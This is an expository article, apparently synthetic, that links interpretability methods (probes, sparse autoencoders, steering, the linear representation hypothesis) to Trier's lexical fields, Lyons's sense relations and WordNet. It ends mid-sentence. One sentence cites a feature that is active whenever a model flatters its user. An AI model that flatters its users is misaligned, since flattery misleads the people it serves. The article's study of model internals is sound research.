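# Lexical fields and semantic networks in language models: how concepts are organised in activations and how to read them

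## What does it mean to read a concept off a model's activations?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists step by step, and turns the result back into text. Interpretability research tries to explain what the numbers do in terms a person can follow. Much of it looks for concepts, meaning patterns in the numbers that go with Paris, cats or happiness. The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this conceptual interpretability. Linguists had long faced a similar problem with vocabulary. Jost Trier described words as forming fields, whose members divide a domain between them. John Lyons described a web of specific relations, such as "is a kind of" and "is the opposite of". Either description might fit the inside of a language model, or neither might, and the answer affects what we can conclude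 from finding a concept there.

Suppose a researcher wants to detect when a model is processing text about birds. She collects a few hundred sentences about robins, sparrows and pigeons and as many about hammers, buses and chairs. She records the model's activations for each sentence and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. Then she gives the model a new sentence, "The owl turned its head", and the probe's score passes the threshold for "bird", even though no training sentence mentioned an owl. It looks as though the model treats owls as birds and the probe has found where its activations encode this.

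Perhaps so. But the probe would also fire if it had picked up animals in general, since every bird in the training set was an animal and nothing in the other pile was. It would fire, too, if it measured only how close a text lies to the word "bird", in the loose way that "owl", "nest" and "feather" are all close to it. Other test sentences would separate these possibilities, roughly like this:

| Sentence about | If the probe found birds | If it found animals | If it found nearness to "bird" |
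|---|---|---|---|
| an owl | fires | fires | fires |
| a trout | silent | fires | probably silent |
| an empty nest | silent | silent | fires |

The owl sentence is the one row on which all the readings agree, so it gives no reason to prefer any of them.

Each reading corresponds to a different structure. A probe for birds depends on a sense relation, which is a specific relation of meaning between words. In this case the relation is hyponymy, because an owl is a kind of bird. A probe for animals detects a domain, the area of meaning that a lexical field covers, to which owls, trout and dogs all belong. A probe for nearness to "bird" detects graded similarity, a single number for how alike two things are that doesn't specify how they are related. These terms are an interpretation of the engineering; no interpretability study appears to have framed its hypothesis in Trier's or Lyons's words.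 The ambiguity is familiar in the field. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) raises it about a pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. That response alone would fit a pattern for bridges, or for famous landmarks, just as well.

### From text to vectors

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "Owl" might be one token and "owlet" two.

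The model looks up an embedding for each token. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that is the same wherever the token occurs. Beckmann and Queloz liken it to a basic definition that ignores context. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector, and usually from the vectors of earlier tokens as well, and adds it to the vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. In "The owl turned its head", the token "head" has one activation after the eighth layer and a different one after the ninth, which may by then carry information about the owl. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) examined two Llama models in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. An activation has 3,072 numbers in the smaller model and 8,192 in the larger.

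At the far end the model has to pick the next token. It holds another fixed vector for every token, the unembedding, and scores each candidate by matching its unembedding against the final activation. After "The owl turned its", the unembedding of "head" should match well and that of "carburettor" badly. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the rule as

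P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)),

where λ(x) is the final activation for the context x, γ(y) is the unembedding of the candidate token y, and the dot stands for the inner product, explained below. A better match means a higher probability. (They call λ(x) an "embedding", a common usage and a confusing one: λ(x) changes with the context, while the embedding that a model looks up for an input token never does.)

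### Directions, angles and the Gram matrix

Several thousand numbers can locate a point in a space, just as two numbers locate a point on a map. A direction is an arrow in that space. Kozlowski and Boutyline build an arrow from bad to good using ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible". For each pair, they subtract the negative word's vector from the positive word's vector, and then they average the ten differences. Another word's score for goodness is its projection, which is how far its vector extends along the arrow.

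The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Suppose a toy model represents each word with two numbers, with "owl" at (3, 4), "robin" at (4, 3) and "hammer" at (4, −3). The inner product of "owl" and "robin" is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the product of the vectors' lengths, here 5 × 5, which gives 0.96. For "owl" and "hammer", the cosine similarity is 0. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions.

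A Gram matrix is the table of inner products for every pair in a set:

| | owl | robin | hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl | 25 | 24 | 0 |
| robin | 24 | 25 | 7 |
| hammer | 0 | 7 | 25 |

This small table determines every length and angle among the three words, and therefore their whole arrangement, except for rotation or reflection. A cluster of bird words appears in it as a block of large entries.

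A reported cosine depends on a choice of inner product, even when nobody mentions one. Park and colleagues point out that training depends on the unembeddings and final activations only through the output probabilities. If we halve the second number in every unembedding and double the second number in every final activation, every score stays the same, so the model behaves identically. But if the toy vectors are unembeddings, this change moves "owl" to (3, 2) and "hammer" to (4, −1.5), which raises their cosine from 0 to about 0.58. Any invertible linear change of the unembeddings, with the matching change to the activations, also preserves the model's predictions but can change the cosines, so the predictions give no reason to prefer one cosine over another. Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word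 and the sex of the person it names, are at right angles.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

The bird probe in the opening case is a linear probe, the most common type. It multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The weights form a vector, so training the probe means searching for a direction that separates the labelled examples. The researcher's choice of labels limits what she can find. If the non-bird examples are all hammers and buses, the probe isn't trained to distinguish a bird from a trout. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that a successful probe shows that information can be decoded, which is a weaker claim than that the model uses it.

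A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, with a penalty that keeps most of the set at zero. The best-known example, trained on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, has 34 million units, of which only about 100 are active at a time, according to Chalmers. Each learned direction is called a dictionary feature. A person or another model labels it afterwards, based on the texts that activate it most strongly. For the owl sentence, a sparse autoencoder might return one feature for birds, one for movements of the head and one for the past tense.

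Researchers think the stock of features is so large because models store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles to each other. They overlap slightly, which causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates others. This makes the geometry harder to interpret, since two directions may overlap because the features have related meanings or because the model has too few dimensions to keep them separate.

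Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The researcher adds a vector during a run and watches what happens to the output. Kozlowski and Boutyline use the formula

w′ = w + α‖w‖f̂,

where w is the original activation, ‖w‖ its length, f̂ the steering direction scaled to length 1, and α the strength of the push. They set α to 0.33, which makes the push a third as long as the activation it alters. In their set-up one might push the token "piano" towards "beautiful" and then ask the model whether it finds a piano more soft or more hard. The owner of the bird probe could add her direction to the activation for "hammer" and see whether the model starts to write about feathers.

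### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors all rely on the assumption that a concept is something like a direction. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it became popular only recently. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. It also finds that a large share of this literature invokes the hypothesis to justify its methods without testing it.

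Researchers also mean different things by the linear representation hypothesis. Park and colleagues distinguish three versions. In the first, a concept such as male/female is a line in the space, so the step from "king" to "queen" runs parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". In the second, the concept is a quantity that a linear probe can measure. In the third, it is a change that adding a vector produces without altering other concepts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same. The version about parallel steps doesn't suit "bird" well, because "bird" has no opposite to subtract. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extend the formal treatment to such concepts, including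 whether the output is about an animal.

The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a linear direction, has known counterexamples, such as the circle in which some models arrange the days of the week. The weak form, that some features are linear directions, is hard to refute because, as Lee and colleagues observe, its defenders can always reply that a feature that fails the test was not one of the "some". They want each claim to specify a model, a place in the model, a feature and a set of data, and to state whether the information is merely present or the model also uses it. For the opening case, the claim might be that at layer 20 of this model, over these sentences, a linear readout distinguishes birds from everything else with at most 5 per cent error. This is narrower than "the model has a bird direction", but much better, because an error rate above 5 per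 cent would refute it.

"Many concepts correspond to directions" is a reasonable working assumption on these terms, but it leaves open how the directions lie relative to one another. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a compact version of the hypothesis, in which an activation h is a sum of concept vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. The sum does not constrain the angles between these vectors. The directions for bird, fish and hammer might all be at right angles, or bird and fish might share a large component that hammer lacks. A linear probe for birds could succeed in either case.

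The choice also matters for theories of meaning. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) contrasts two accounts of how a model might capture the meaning of "king". The meaning could lie in the word's position among neighbours such as "queen" and "prince", or it could be a compound of features such as masculine, royal and leader. Grindrod argues that the success of sparse autoencoders does not establish the compound account, though it seems to favour it, because being able to rebuild a vector from parts does not make those parts units of meaning.

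### Words, senses and concepts

"Crane" can mean a wading bird or a lifting machine. A model gives the token the same embedding in "The crane stood in the marsh" and "The crane lifted the beam", so only the later layers, which take in the surrounding words, can distinguish the two senses. The same problem arises with "ring", "spring" and "bank", which Braun (2026) lists in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. A probe for birds should fire on "crane" in the first sentence but not in the second, and if it fires in both, it is detecting the word rather than the concept.

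A concept is a further step away, because a researcher attributes it to the model. English "owl" and German "Eule" are two words, but a model that handled them alike might be said to have one concept for both. There is no settled definition of a concept. Park and colleagues define it as any factor of variation that can change in isolation. Whether a text is in French or English therefore counts as a concept, although it is no part of what "owl" means. Chalmers uses the term for internal items that stand for things in the world or for categories of them, and doubts that every interpretable feature is one. For example, a feature that is active whenever a model flatters its user may mark a disposition to flatter without the model having the concept of flattery.

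Researchers often get their concepts from words. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts the model with "Tell me about {word}.", records the activation just before the reply begins, and subtracts the average activation for other words in the same slot. It treats the difference as the vector for that word's concept. Kozlowski and Boutyline average over four prompts of this type, one of which asks for a definition. The subtraction removes what all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that an answer is due, but not ambiguity in the word itself, so the vector for "crane" might represent the bird, the machine or a blend of the two.

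This is why it is safer to speak of words even when we are interested in concepts. Two people can agree that "owl" occurs in a sentence even if they disagree about whether the model has the concept of an owl. Trier and Lyons also wrote about words, and WordNet, a hand-built database of English, records the senses of each word and how they are related. A word can stand in for a sense if the words are chosen carefully. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) studies chains such as owl, bird, animal. It uses only nouns that appear in WordNet, match an entry in the token vocabulary of Google's Gemma model, and have a single sense within the set under study. The resulting vocabulary is less ambiguous than ordinary English, with few words like "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

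## How did Trier and Lyons explain what gives a word its meaning?

The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure thought that the existence of owls could not by itself give "owl" its meaning. His *Course in General Linguistics*, published in 1916, three years after his death, describes a language as a system in which each word has its value only because the others exist beside it. Theisen (2025), in *Lexikologie*, quotes the German version of his example: "denken", "meinen" and "glauben", roughly "think", "be of the opinion" and "believe". If "meinen" did not exist, its whole content would pass to the other two, and people would have to report their opinions with "denken" or "glauben".

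Trier (1968) gives a clearer example from grammar in *Altes und Neues vom sprachlichen Feld*, a lecture looking back on his own theory. A man steps out of his house and finds the street wet. In standard German he says "es hat geregnet" (it has rained). "Es regnete" (it rained) would be a mistake, because the perfect connects a past event to the present, while the simple past separates it from the present. Trier argues that each form has this meaning only because the language also has the other. A linguist can list all the tenses and speech sounds of a language, but not all its words, so Trier divided the vocabulary into smaller groups, which he called fields.

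### How a field divides a domain

Trier says that the idea of the lexical field came from a practical difficulty and that Saussure gave him a clearer view of interdependence, though textbooks tend to present the field as an application of Saussure. Historical linguists were tracing how the names for a given concept had changed over the centuries. This method works for "left", because the concept stayed the same while the German word changed from medieval "winster" to modern "links". It fails for honour, envy or education, because these concepts change along with the words. The linguist Ernst Tappolet, writing in 1926, judged such concepts unsuitable for the method. Trier instead traced the whole group of concepts to which they belonged.

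Trier's 1931 book on German words for the intellect opens by saying that when somebody utters a word, its opposite comes to mind (Theisen reprints the page). Trier adds that the opposite is only one of the word's conceptual relatives, and not the most important. The word and its relatives form an ordered whole, the word field, which corresponds to a more or less closed complex of concepts. Lyons (1999), in *Diachrony and Synchrony in Twentieth-Century Lexical Semantics*, recalls that the semanticist Stephen Ullmann picked 1931 as the most crucial date in the history of the subject, partly because of this book. A 1934 paper then made the idea widely known.

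Cann (2011), in *Sense Relations*, reduces Trier's theory to three claims:

- The meaning of a word depends on the meanings of all the other words in the same conceptual domain.
- A field has no gaps, so its words together cover a connected stretch of conceptual space.
- When one word changes its meaning, the structure of the whole field changes.

School grades are the easiest illustration. Trier compared three scales that German schools used in the early twentieth century:

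| Rank | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sehr gut (very good) | sehr gut | sehr gut |
| 2 | gut (good) | gut | gut |
| 3 | genügend (sufficient) | genügend | befriedigend (satisfactory) |
| 4 | mangelhaft (deficient) | mangelhaft | ausreichend (adequate) |
| 5 | | ungenügend (insufficient) | mangelhaft |
| 6 | | | ungenügend |

A parent who reads "mangelhaft" on a report can't tell how bad the mark is without knowing the scale. It is the worst mark on scale A but the second worst on scale B, where nobody has redefined it but "ungenügend" has been added below it. The rank of "sehr gut" also depends on the scale. It is the best mark on all three scales, but the second best on another that Theisen prints, which has "mit Auszeichnung" (with distinction) above it.

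All three claims hold here almost by construction, because an authority fixes the list, every pupil must get exactly one grade, and the grades have no content apart from their order. Trier himself called this field artificial. The example makes the theory clear, but it is weak evidence that "owl" or "honour" works the same way.

### Words for knowledge, 1200 and 1300

In his best-known example, Trier compared the key words for knowledge in Middle High German, the German of the high Middle Ages, at two dates about a century apart.

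| Word | About 1200 | About 1300 |
|---|---|---|
| kunst | courtly skills and learning | particular branches of knowledge, with no reference to rank |
| list | skills and learning outside the courtly sphere | no longer a key word for knowledge; survives in a somewhat different sense |
| wizzen | not yet a key word | knowledge in general, and technical ability |
| wisheit | knowledge of every kind, human and divine, including kunst and list | spiritual and religious wisdom, apart from the other two |

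According to Trier, the choice between "kunst" and "list" in 1200 depended on social standing as well as on the skill. A knight's handling of weapons was a "kunst", but a common man-at-arms's was only a "list". Writing poetry was a "kunst", while medicine, astronomy and the crafts were "liste". "Wisheit" covered both, as well as knowledge of God.

By 1300 "wizzen" had joined the group and "list" had left it. Trier argued that the line between courtly and other skills had disappeared, and with it the place that "list" had occupied, so "wizzen" did not take over the meaning of "list" in the way that "links" took over the meaning of "winster". "Kunst" kept its form but changed its meaning, because it no longer contrasted with "list". "Wisheit" changed most, from the general term covering "kunst" and "list" to a separate term alongside "kunst" and "wizzen". Trier saw in these changes the break-up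 of a worldview in which all knowledge formed one religious and social order.

Trier took the word "field" from Günther Ipsen, who had used it in 1924. He says it soon made him think of the field in a horse race, in which the runners move forward together and keep changing places, so he thought the word suited such changes. He also compared a field to a net thrown over a domain, whose knots determine which concepts speakers have available. Speakers who know only one net take its divisions for divisions in the world. They notice the net only when they compare it with that of another language or of an earlier state of their own.

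### Gaps, overlaps and tulips

Other scholars read the same medieval texts and did not find the pattern. One of them, Scheidweiler, found authors who used a single word in quite different senses, and concluded that "kunst" and "list" did not have the values Trier gave them. Trier had conceded that one poem used the two interchangeably, and explained such cases as periods of transition in which a field becomes fluid. Scheidweiler replied that the whole period must then have been one of transition. This is a serious problem for the theory, because if any disorder counts as transition, no text could show that a field was never orderly.

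Trier himself gave up the idea that words fit together without overlap. Ipsen had imagined a jigsaw puzzle in which each piece takes its outline from its neighbours, and Richard Moritz Meyer had used much the same image in 1910. In the 1968 lecture, Trier reproaches himself for not correcting this picture sooner and mentions objections by the linguist Els Oksaar. He replaces the puzzle pieces with star-shaped cores whose outermost rays reach in between the rays of neighbouring stars. "Cup" and "mug" overlap in this way, since most cups are plainly not mugs but some vessels could go by either name. Trier insisted that the words still depend on each other. That is reasonable, since two words can limit each other without a sharp border between them, but it leaves open how strongly they do so.

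Cann raises the more basic difficulty that the account is somewhat circular, because we can identify a conceptual domain only through the meanings of the words in it. To check whether the Middle High German words for knowledge covered their domain without gaps, for example, we would need to know where the domain ends. If we draw its boundary around whatever "kunst", "list" and "wisheit" meant, they cover it by definition, and we learn nothing about medieval German. Cann adds that the theory had little or no power to predict how a field would change or which gaps could remain in it. For instance, it doesn't explain why English has "walk", "run", "hop" and "crawl" but no single verb for moving on legs.

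Cann's most serious objection is that the theory requires speakers to know too much. If the meaning of "tulip" depends on all the other words in its field, then someone who knows the meaning must know "daffodil", "crocus", "trillium", "erythronium", "brunsvigia" and the rest of the bulbs. Hardly any botanist knows them all. The theory also implies, implausibly, that "tulip" would change its meaning if botanists decided that one of these plants grew from a rhizome and not a bulb, because the field would lose a member.

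Trier's partial reply was to compare fields with the sound system of a language, which speakers use faultlessly but cannot describe. A speaker who hesitates between two words must have some grasp of the field, though only of the part they have in mind at that moment, and this grasp varies between speakers. Cann anticipates this reply and allows that speakers can know a field more or less deeply, but argues that the problem returns when we ask what a word means in the language rather than to one speaker.

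Another reply is that the bulbs don't form a lexical field. Coseriu (1973), in *Einführung in die strukturelle Betrachtung des Wortschatzes*, separates everyday vocabulary from the terminologies of science and technology. A list of botanical names follows divisions among plants that botanists have established, so it is a classification of things rather than a structure of meanings. On that view, "brunsvigia" doesn't help determine the meaning of "tulip". However, this reply doesn't cover common words. A learner can know the Russian verb for "walk" before learning the verbs for "run" and "jump", and a small child uses its first word correctly before it has any others to contrast it with.

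By 1968 Trier was claiming less. Following Leo Weisgerber, a linguist who did much to develop the theory, he described the field as one of several forces that keep a word's meaning stable. Its influence is strongest where meaning depends more on human convention than on the nature of the thing named. It would presumably be stronger for "honour" than for "owl", though Trier thought it worth comparing even how medieval and modern German divide up the animal world.

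### Which words belong to a field?

Trier's successors needed a way to decide which words belonged to a field. Much of their disagreement was about two ways in which words can be related. Words have a paradigmatic relation when a speaker chooses between them for the same place in a sentence, as with "owl" and "robin" in "The … flew off". They have a syntagmatic relation when they combine, as "owl" does with "hoot". Trier's examples were mostly paradigmatic. In 1934 Walter Porzig drew attention to syntagmatic pairs such as "bark" and "dog" or "blond" and "hair", in which the meaning of one word involves the other. Explaining "bark", for example, requires mentioning dogs. Porzig based his elementary fields on such pairs and did not need to mark out a large domain beforehand.

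Coseriu wanted to keep fields apart from mere association. He took a list by the linguist Charles Bally of everything that the French word "bœuf" (ox) calls to mind, and sorted it:

- "Cow", "bull" and "calf" stand in opposition to "ox", and belong to its field.
- Horns and chewing the cud could at most help to define an ox.
- "Bellow" is linked to "ox" by an implication between the words, much as "bark" is to "dog".
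- Ploughs and ploughing often turn up around oxen, but that is a fact about farms.
- Strength, patience and slowness are ideas that people have about the animal, and have no basis in the language.

Coseriu argued that associations of this sort, unlike oppositions, have no natural limit, because one can always imagine a context in which another would fit. By this standard, a bird probe that responds to text about an empty nest has detected an association rather than a lexical field.

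In 1974, Adrienne Lehrer gave a broader working definition of a lexical field as a group of words closely related in meaning, often under a general term. She included words that contrast within one part of speech and also related words from other parts of speech, such as "fly" and "wing", or "tutor" and "tuition". Her definition matches what most people would call a topic, but it relies on words being "closely related", which itself needs a test.

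In a chapter of Kastovsky's *Perspektiven der lexikalischen Semantik* (1980), Leonhard Lipka proposed three conditions for membership in a lexical field. The words must stand in direct opposition in the same position in a sentence, they must share at least one specific component of meaning, and linguists must establish membership by an objective procedure. "Chair" and "bench" qualify because one can replace the other and both name furniture for sitting on. The verb "fly" and the noun "wing" fail the first condition because they cannot fill the same position in a sentence.

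Lipka's procedure drew on Klaus Baumgärtner, who had shown how to find components of meaning by paraphrase. If competent speakers accept "Der Mann geht schnell über die Straße" (the man goes fast across the street) as a paraphrase of "Der Mann läuft über die Straße" (the man runs across the street), then "fast" is a component of "laufen", and "gehen" is the more general verb. Lipka asked for the judgement of more than one speaker. His test reduces the circularity that Cann complains of, because the linguist no longer has to decide in advance what the domain is. But it doesn't give fields sharp boundaries, and Lipka admitted that deciding on particular words was difficult and that a field might have a centre and a periphery.

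### Lyons and the named relations

The British linguist John Lyons started from the relations between words. In *Introduction to Theoretical Linguistics*, Lyons (1968) argued that the sense of a word is "identical with" the set of its relations to other items in the same lexical system, rather than merely dependent on them. He specified that these relations hold between words, not between senses determined beforehand. He saw a practical advantage in this, since linguists could describe the structure of a vocabulary without taking a position on what concepts or ideas are.

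Saussure and Trier had said that words limit one another's meanings. Lyons named the different ways they do this and gave a logical test for each. As Lipka (1992) explains in *An Outline of English Lexicology*, the test is to put two words in turn into the same place in a sentence and see what the truth of one sentence implies about the other. If "The sheikh was wealthy" and "The sheikh was rich" imply each other, then "wealthy" and "rich" are synonyms. Lyons held that a vocabulary gets its structure from relations other than synonymy, which he regarded as unimportant to that structure because a language without synonyms could still express everything, if less elegantly.

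| Relation | Example | What follows from what | Symmetric? | Transitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyponymy | owl, bird | if x is an owl, x is a bird, but not the reverse | no | yes |
| Incompatibility | owl, robin | if x is an owl, x is not a robin | yes | no |
| Complementarity | dead, alive | x is dead exactly when x is not alive | yes | no |
| Antonymy (Lyons's narrow sense) | hot, cold | if x is hot, x is not cold, but x may be neither | yes | no |
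| Converseness | above, below | x is above y exactly when y is below x | yes | no |

A relation is symmetric if it always holds in both directions. It is transitive if, whenever it links A to B and B to C, it also links A to C.

In Cann's definition, X is a **hyponym** of Y if anything that has the property expressed by X also has the property expressed by Y. "Owl" is a hyponym of "bird", for example, because ∀x (owl(x) → bird(x)). The definition doesn't require anything with the property expressed by X to exist, so "phoenix" can also be a hyponym of "bird". Hyponymy is transitive, so if a foal is a horse and a horse is an animal, a foal is an animal. It also runs in only one direction, so it produces a hierarchy, and no symmetric score such as cosine similarity can express it on its own.

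In his later work Lyons proposed that a hyponym has the meaning of a more general word plus a modifier, so "mare" means "female horse" and "lamb" means "immature sheep". Cann finds that this works only for part of the vocabulary. "Horse" would have to mean "equine animal", which doesn't explain the word, and nobody can say exactly what kind of walk a saunter is.

**Incompatibility** holds between words that exclude each other: ∀x (owl(x) → ¬robin(x)). It isn't transitive. "Owl" is incompatible with "trout", and "trout" with "bird", but an owl is a bird. Incompatibility does pass down a hierarchy. Since nothing is both a bird and a fish, nothing is both an owl and a trout, so one exclusion between general terms can imply thousands between the terms under them. Co-hyponyms, words under the same general term, usually exclude one another, but only if they divide it on the same principle. "Novel"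 and "paperback" both name kinds of book, but a novel can be a paperback, because one word concerns the contents and the other the binding. Lipka likewise restricts incompatibility to words on a single dimension, such as colour, sex or age. Words such as "red" and "round" differ in meaning but are not incompatible, because something can be both.

**Complementarity** is incompatibility between two words that leave no third option. If an animal is not dead, it is alive. The rule applies only to things that could be one or the other. Cann gives the example of a rock, which isn't male just because it isn't female.

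Lyons used **antonymy** only for opposites that come in degrees, such as "hot" and "cold". Hot water is not cold, but water that is not hot may be warm. These words imply a standard of comparison, so a tall person is tall for a human being, not for a building. Their comparative forms behave like converses, so "X is bigger than Y" means the same as "Y is smaller than X".

**Converseness** links words that describe the same situation from opposite directions, such as "husband" and "wife" or "buy" and "sell". If John bought the car from Bill, Bill sold it to John. The symmetry in the table refers to the link between the words, so if "above" is the converse of "below", "below" is also the converse of "above". The relation that "above" describes is not symmetric, because if the lamp is above the desk, the desk is not above the lamp.

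We can identify these relations only if we know which sense of a word is meant. "Rich" is a synonym of "wealthy" when it describes a sheikh but not when it describes soil, and calling a person a pig does not imply that he is an animal. Lipka therefore objects that the relations hold between lexical units, each a form with a single sense, rather than between whole words. Opposites also vary with context. Cann notes that the opposite of "red" is "white" for wine and "green" for traffic signals, and that the opposite of a dry wine is a sweet one. This is awkward for the 1968 definition, which equates a word's sense with its set of relations. If we have to separate a word's senses before we can list their relations, something besides the relations must help fix each sense.

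### Domain first, or relations first?

Trier and Lyons both used lexical fields and relations between words to explain meaning. Trier's fields consist of words that depend on one another, and he counted opposites among a word's relatives from the first page of his book. Lyons kept the lexical field, and Lipka's chapter in Kastovsky quotes his definition of it from *Semantics* (1977) as "a paradigmatically and syntagmatically structured subset of the vocabulary". Lyons therefore admitted "bark" and "dog" to one field, as Porzig might have done. Coseriu and Lipka did not, because they accepted only paradigmatic oppositions.

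Trier and Lyons disagreed about whether fields explain the relations between words or the relations explain the fields. Trier started with a domain, such as knowledge, and asked how words divide it up, taking each word's meaning to be its share. Lyons started with pairs of words and the inferences between them, and treated a field as whatever part of the vocabulary these relations connect. One can therefore accept every relation in the table and still ask whether "owl" and "robin" exclude each other because they divide up the domain of birds, or whether the domain is just a convenient name for many such exclusions.

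If English lost the word "sparrow", then on Trier's view its neighbours should spread into the vacant space, and "finch" might come to cover sparrows too. On Lyons's 1968 definition, "owl" would lose one of the relations that make up its sense, its incompatibility with "sparrow". Its sense would strictly have changed, even if speakers went on applying it to the same birds. Lyons therefore still faces the tulip problem in full. He replaced an undefined domain with relations that a linguist can test one at a time, but as long as all of them together make up the sense, knowing a word still requires knowing its neighbours.

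Semanticists have found two ways to keep the relations without this consequence. In componential analysis, a word's meaning is a bundle of parts. If "dog" in its general sense is [CANINE], and "bitch" is [CANINE, FEMALE, ADULT], then hyponymy follows because one bundle contains the other. The weak point is the component left over, here [CANINE]. Cann asks what distinguishes it from the meaning of "dog", and answers that the Latin label merely hides a meaning that cannot be broken into parts.

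The alternative is to leave each meaning whole and state the relations separately, as rules that Rudolf Carnap called meaning postulates. The rule "Every dog is an animal" then constrains how we may use "dog" without being part of what the word means. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore defended this position with an argument much like the one about tulips. They argued that even if dogs are necessarily animals, a person can know what "dog" means without knowing this.

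Lyons moved some way in this direction. He grew more sceptical of components over the years, according to Lipka, and in a 1981 book he defined his relations through entailment and meaning postulates. The postulates support the same inferences as his 1968 definition but do not require those inferences to make up a word's whole sense, which makes the later version easier to defend.

### Networks in psychology and in WordNet

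If we draw each word as a point and each of Lyons's relations as a labelled line, we get a network. Psychologists and computer scientists arrived at much the same picture by asking how a person or a program retrieves information about a word.

Ross Quillian built an early computer model of this kind in the 1960s. Each concept was a node, and the links between nodes had types. One type led from a class to a more general class, another from a concept to something that modified it, and others expressed "and", "or" and the relation of a verb to its subject and object. To compare two words, the program searched outwards from both until the paths met. Given "cry" and "comfort", it found that they met at "sad". It then used the types of the links to explain how the words were related, which a single number for their closeness could not have done. Its explanation was that to cry is to make a sad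 sound, and to comfort someone can be to make them less sad.

In 1969, Quillian and the psychologist Allan Collins tested a simple version of Quillian's semantic network on people. Their hierarchy linked "canary" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal", and stored each fact at the most general level where it applied. Singing was stored with canaries, flying with birds and having skin with animals. To confirm that a canary has skin, a person would have to follow two links and rely on the transitivity of "is a kind of". People did take roughly 75 milliseconds longer for each extra link.

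Later experiments produced results that did not fit the hierarchy. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a chicken is, although both are one link from "bird". They also confirm that a dog is an animal faster than that it is a mammal, although "mammal" is closer to "dog" in the hierarchy. Collins and Elizabeth Loftus responded in 1975 with a theory of spreading activation. Thinking of a concept activates its node, and the activation spreads along links to other nodes, weakening as it goes. Strong links carry more activation than weak ones, so activation from "robin" reaches "bird" sooner than activation from "chicken" does. Two concepts are closely related if many links connect them, and "red" can bring "fire engine" to mind even though neither is a kind of the other.

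Collins and Loftus kept Quillian's types of link and added graded strengths to them. Readers often remember the theory as a web of unlabelled associations, partly because its best-known diagram shows only lines of different lengths, with shorter lines for closer relations. But weak activation can't explain how a person rejects "a mallard is an eagle", because mallards and eagles are both birds and fairly similar. The theory therefore allows a link that marks two kinds of bird as mutually exclusive, which is the relation Lyons called incompatibility. Graded strength explains why some answers come faster than others, but the theory also needs typed links to explain why an answer is yes or no.

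WordNet records the type of each link between meanings, but not its strength. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues began the database at Princeton in 1985 to organise a dictionary by meaning instead of spelling. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of words that share a sense, so "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine belong to different synsets. Hyponymy links the noun synsets into hierarchies, and other links connect parts to wholes, such as "finger" to "hand". Verbs have a counterpart of hyponymy based on manner, so that to march is to walk in a certain way. WordNet lists both "robin" and "penguin" as birds, but doesn't record that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

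WordNet's designers found that people treat "rise" and "fall" as opposites, and likewise "ascend" and "descend", but hesitate over "rise" and "descend", although their senses are just as opposed. WordNet therefore attaches antonymy to particular word forms and not to whole synsets. An adjective with no direct opposite is linked to one through a similar adjective. For example, "ponderous" is similar to "heavy", and "heavy" is the opposite of "light". Lyons's tests of implication would not by themselves have predicted that antonymy depends on the particular words, because the tests concern what sentences imply and not which words speakers have learned to pair.

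WordNet's design also includes fields. In the original version, Miller divided the nouns among about 25 separate hierarchies, such as animal, artefact, food and plant, which he described as corresponding to relatively distinct semantic fields. Each field covers things of one kind, much as Lipka would have wanted. The fields do not group "racket", "ball" and "net" together, though readers would associate all three with tennis, and no chain of "is a kind of" or "is a part of" links leads naturally from one of these words to the next. WordNet's developers came to call this the tennis problem. Later versions added a type of link that joins a word sense to a topic.

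## What would fields, relations and graded similarity each look like in a vector space?

Vectors carry no labels like those on WordNet's links. A researcher who wants to know how a model organises words has to work it out from lengths and angles, and must decide beforehand what pattern each kind of organisation would leave. Any translation of Trier and Lyons into geometry is an interpretation, but a reasonable one looks like this:

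| If words are organised by | Their vectors should show | Test |
|---|---|---|
| fields | a component that the members of a domain share | silhouette or variance ratio |
| typed relations | a reusable transformation, or a test on pairs, for each relation | a map r(x) = Wx + b, tried on new words |
| graded similarity alone | likeness that fades smoothly, with no borders or types | cosine against distance in meaning |

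### Fields as shared components

If "hot" and "cold" belong to a field of temperature, their vectors should have something in common that "loud" and "quiet" lack. We can write the vector of word i in domain k as

xᵢ = dₖ + uᵢ,

where dₖ is the domain component and uᵢ is whatever distinguishes the word from the other members. When dₖ is large, members of the same domain have large inner products with one another. If we then sort the words by domain, the Gram matrix shows a block for each field, and similarity within domains is higher on average than similarity between them.

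The silhouette measures this gap word by word:

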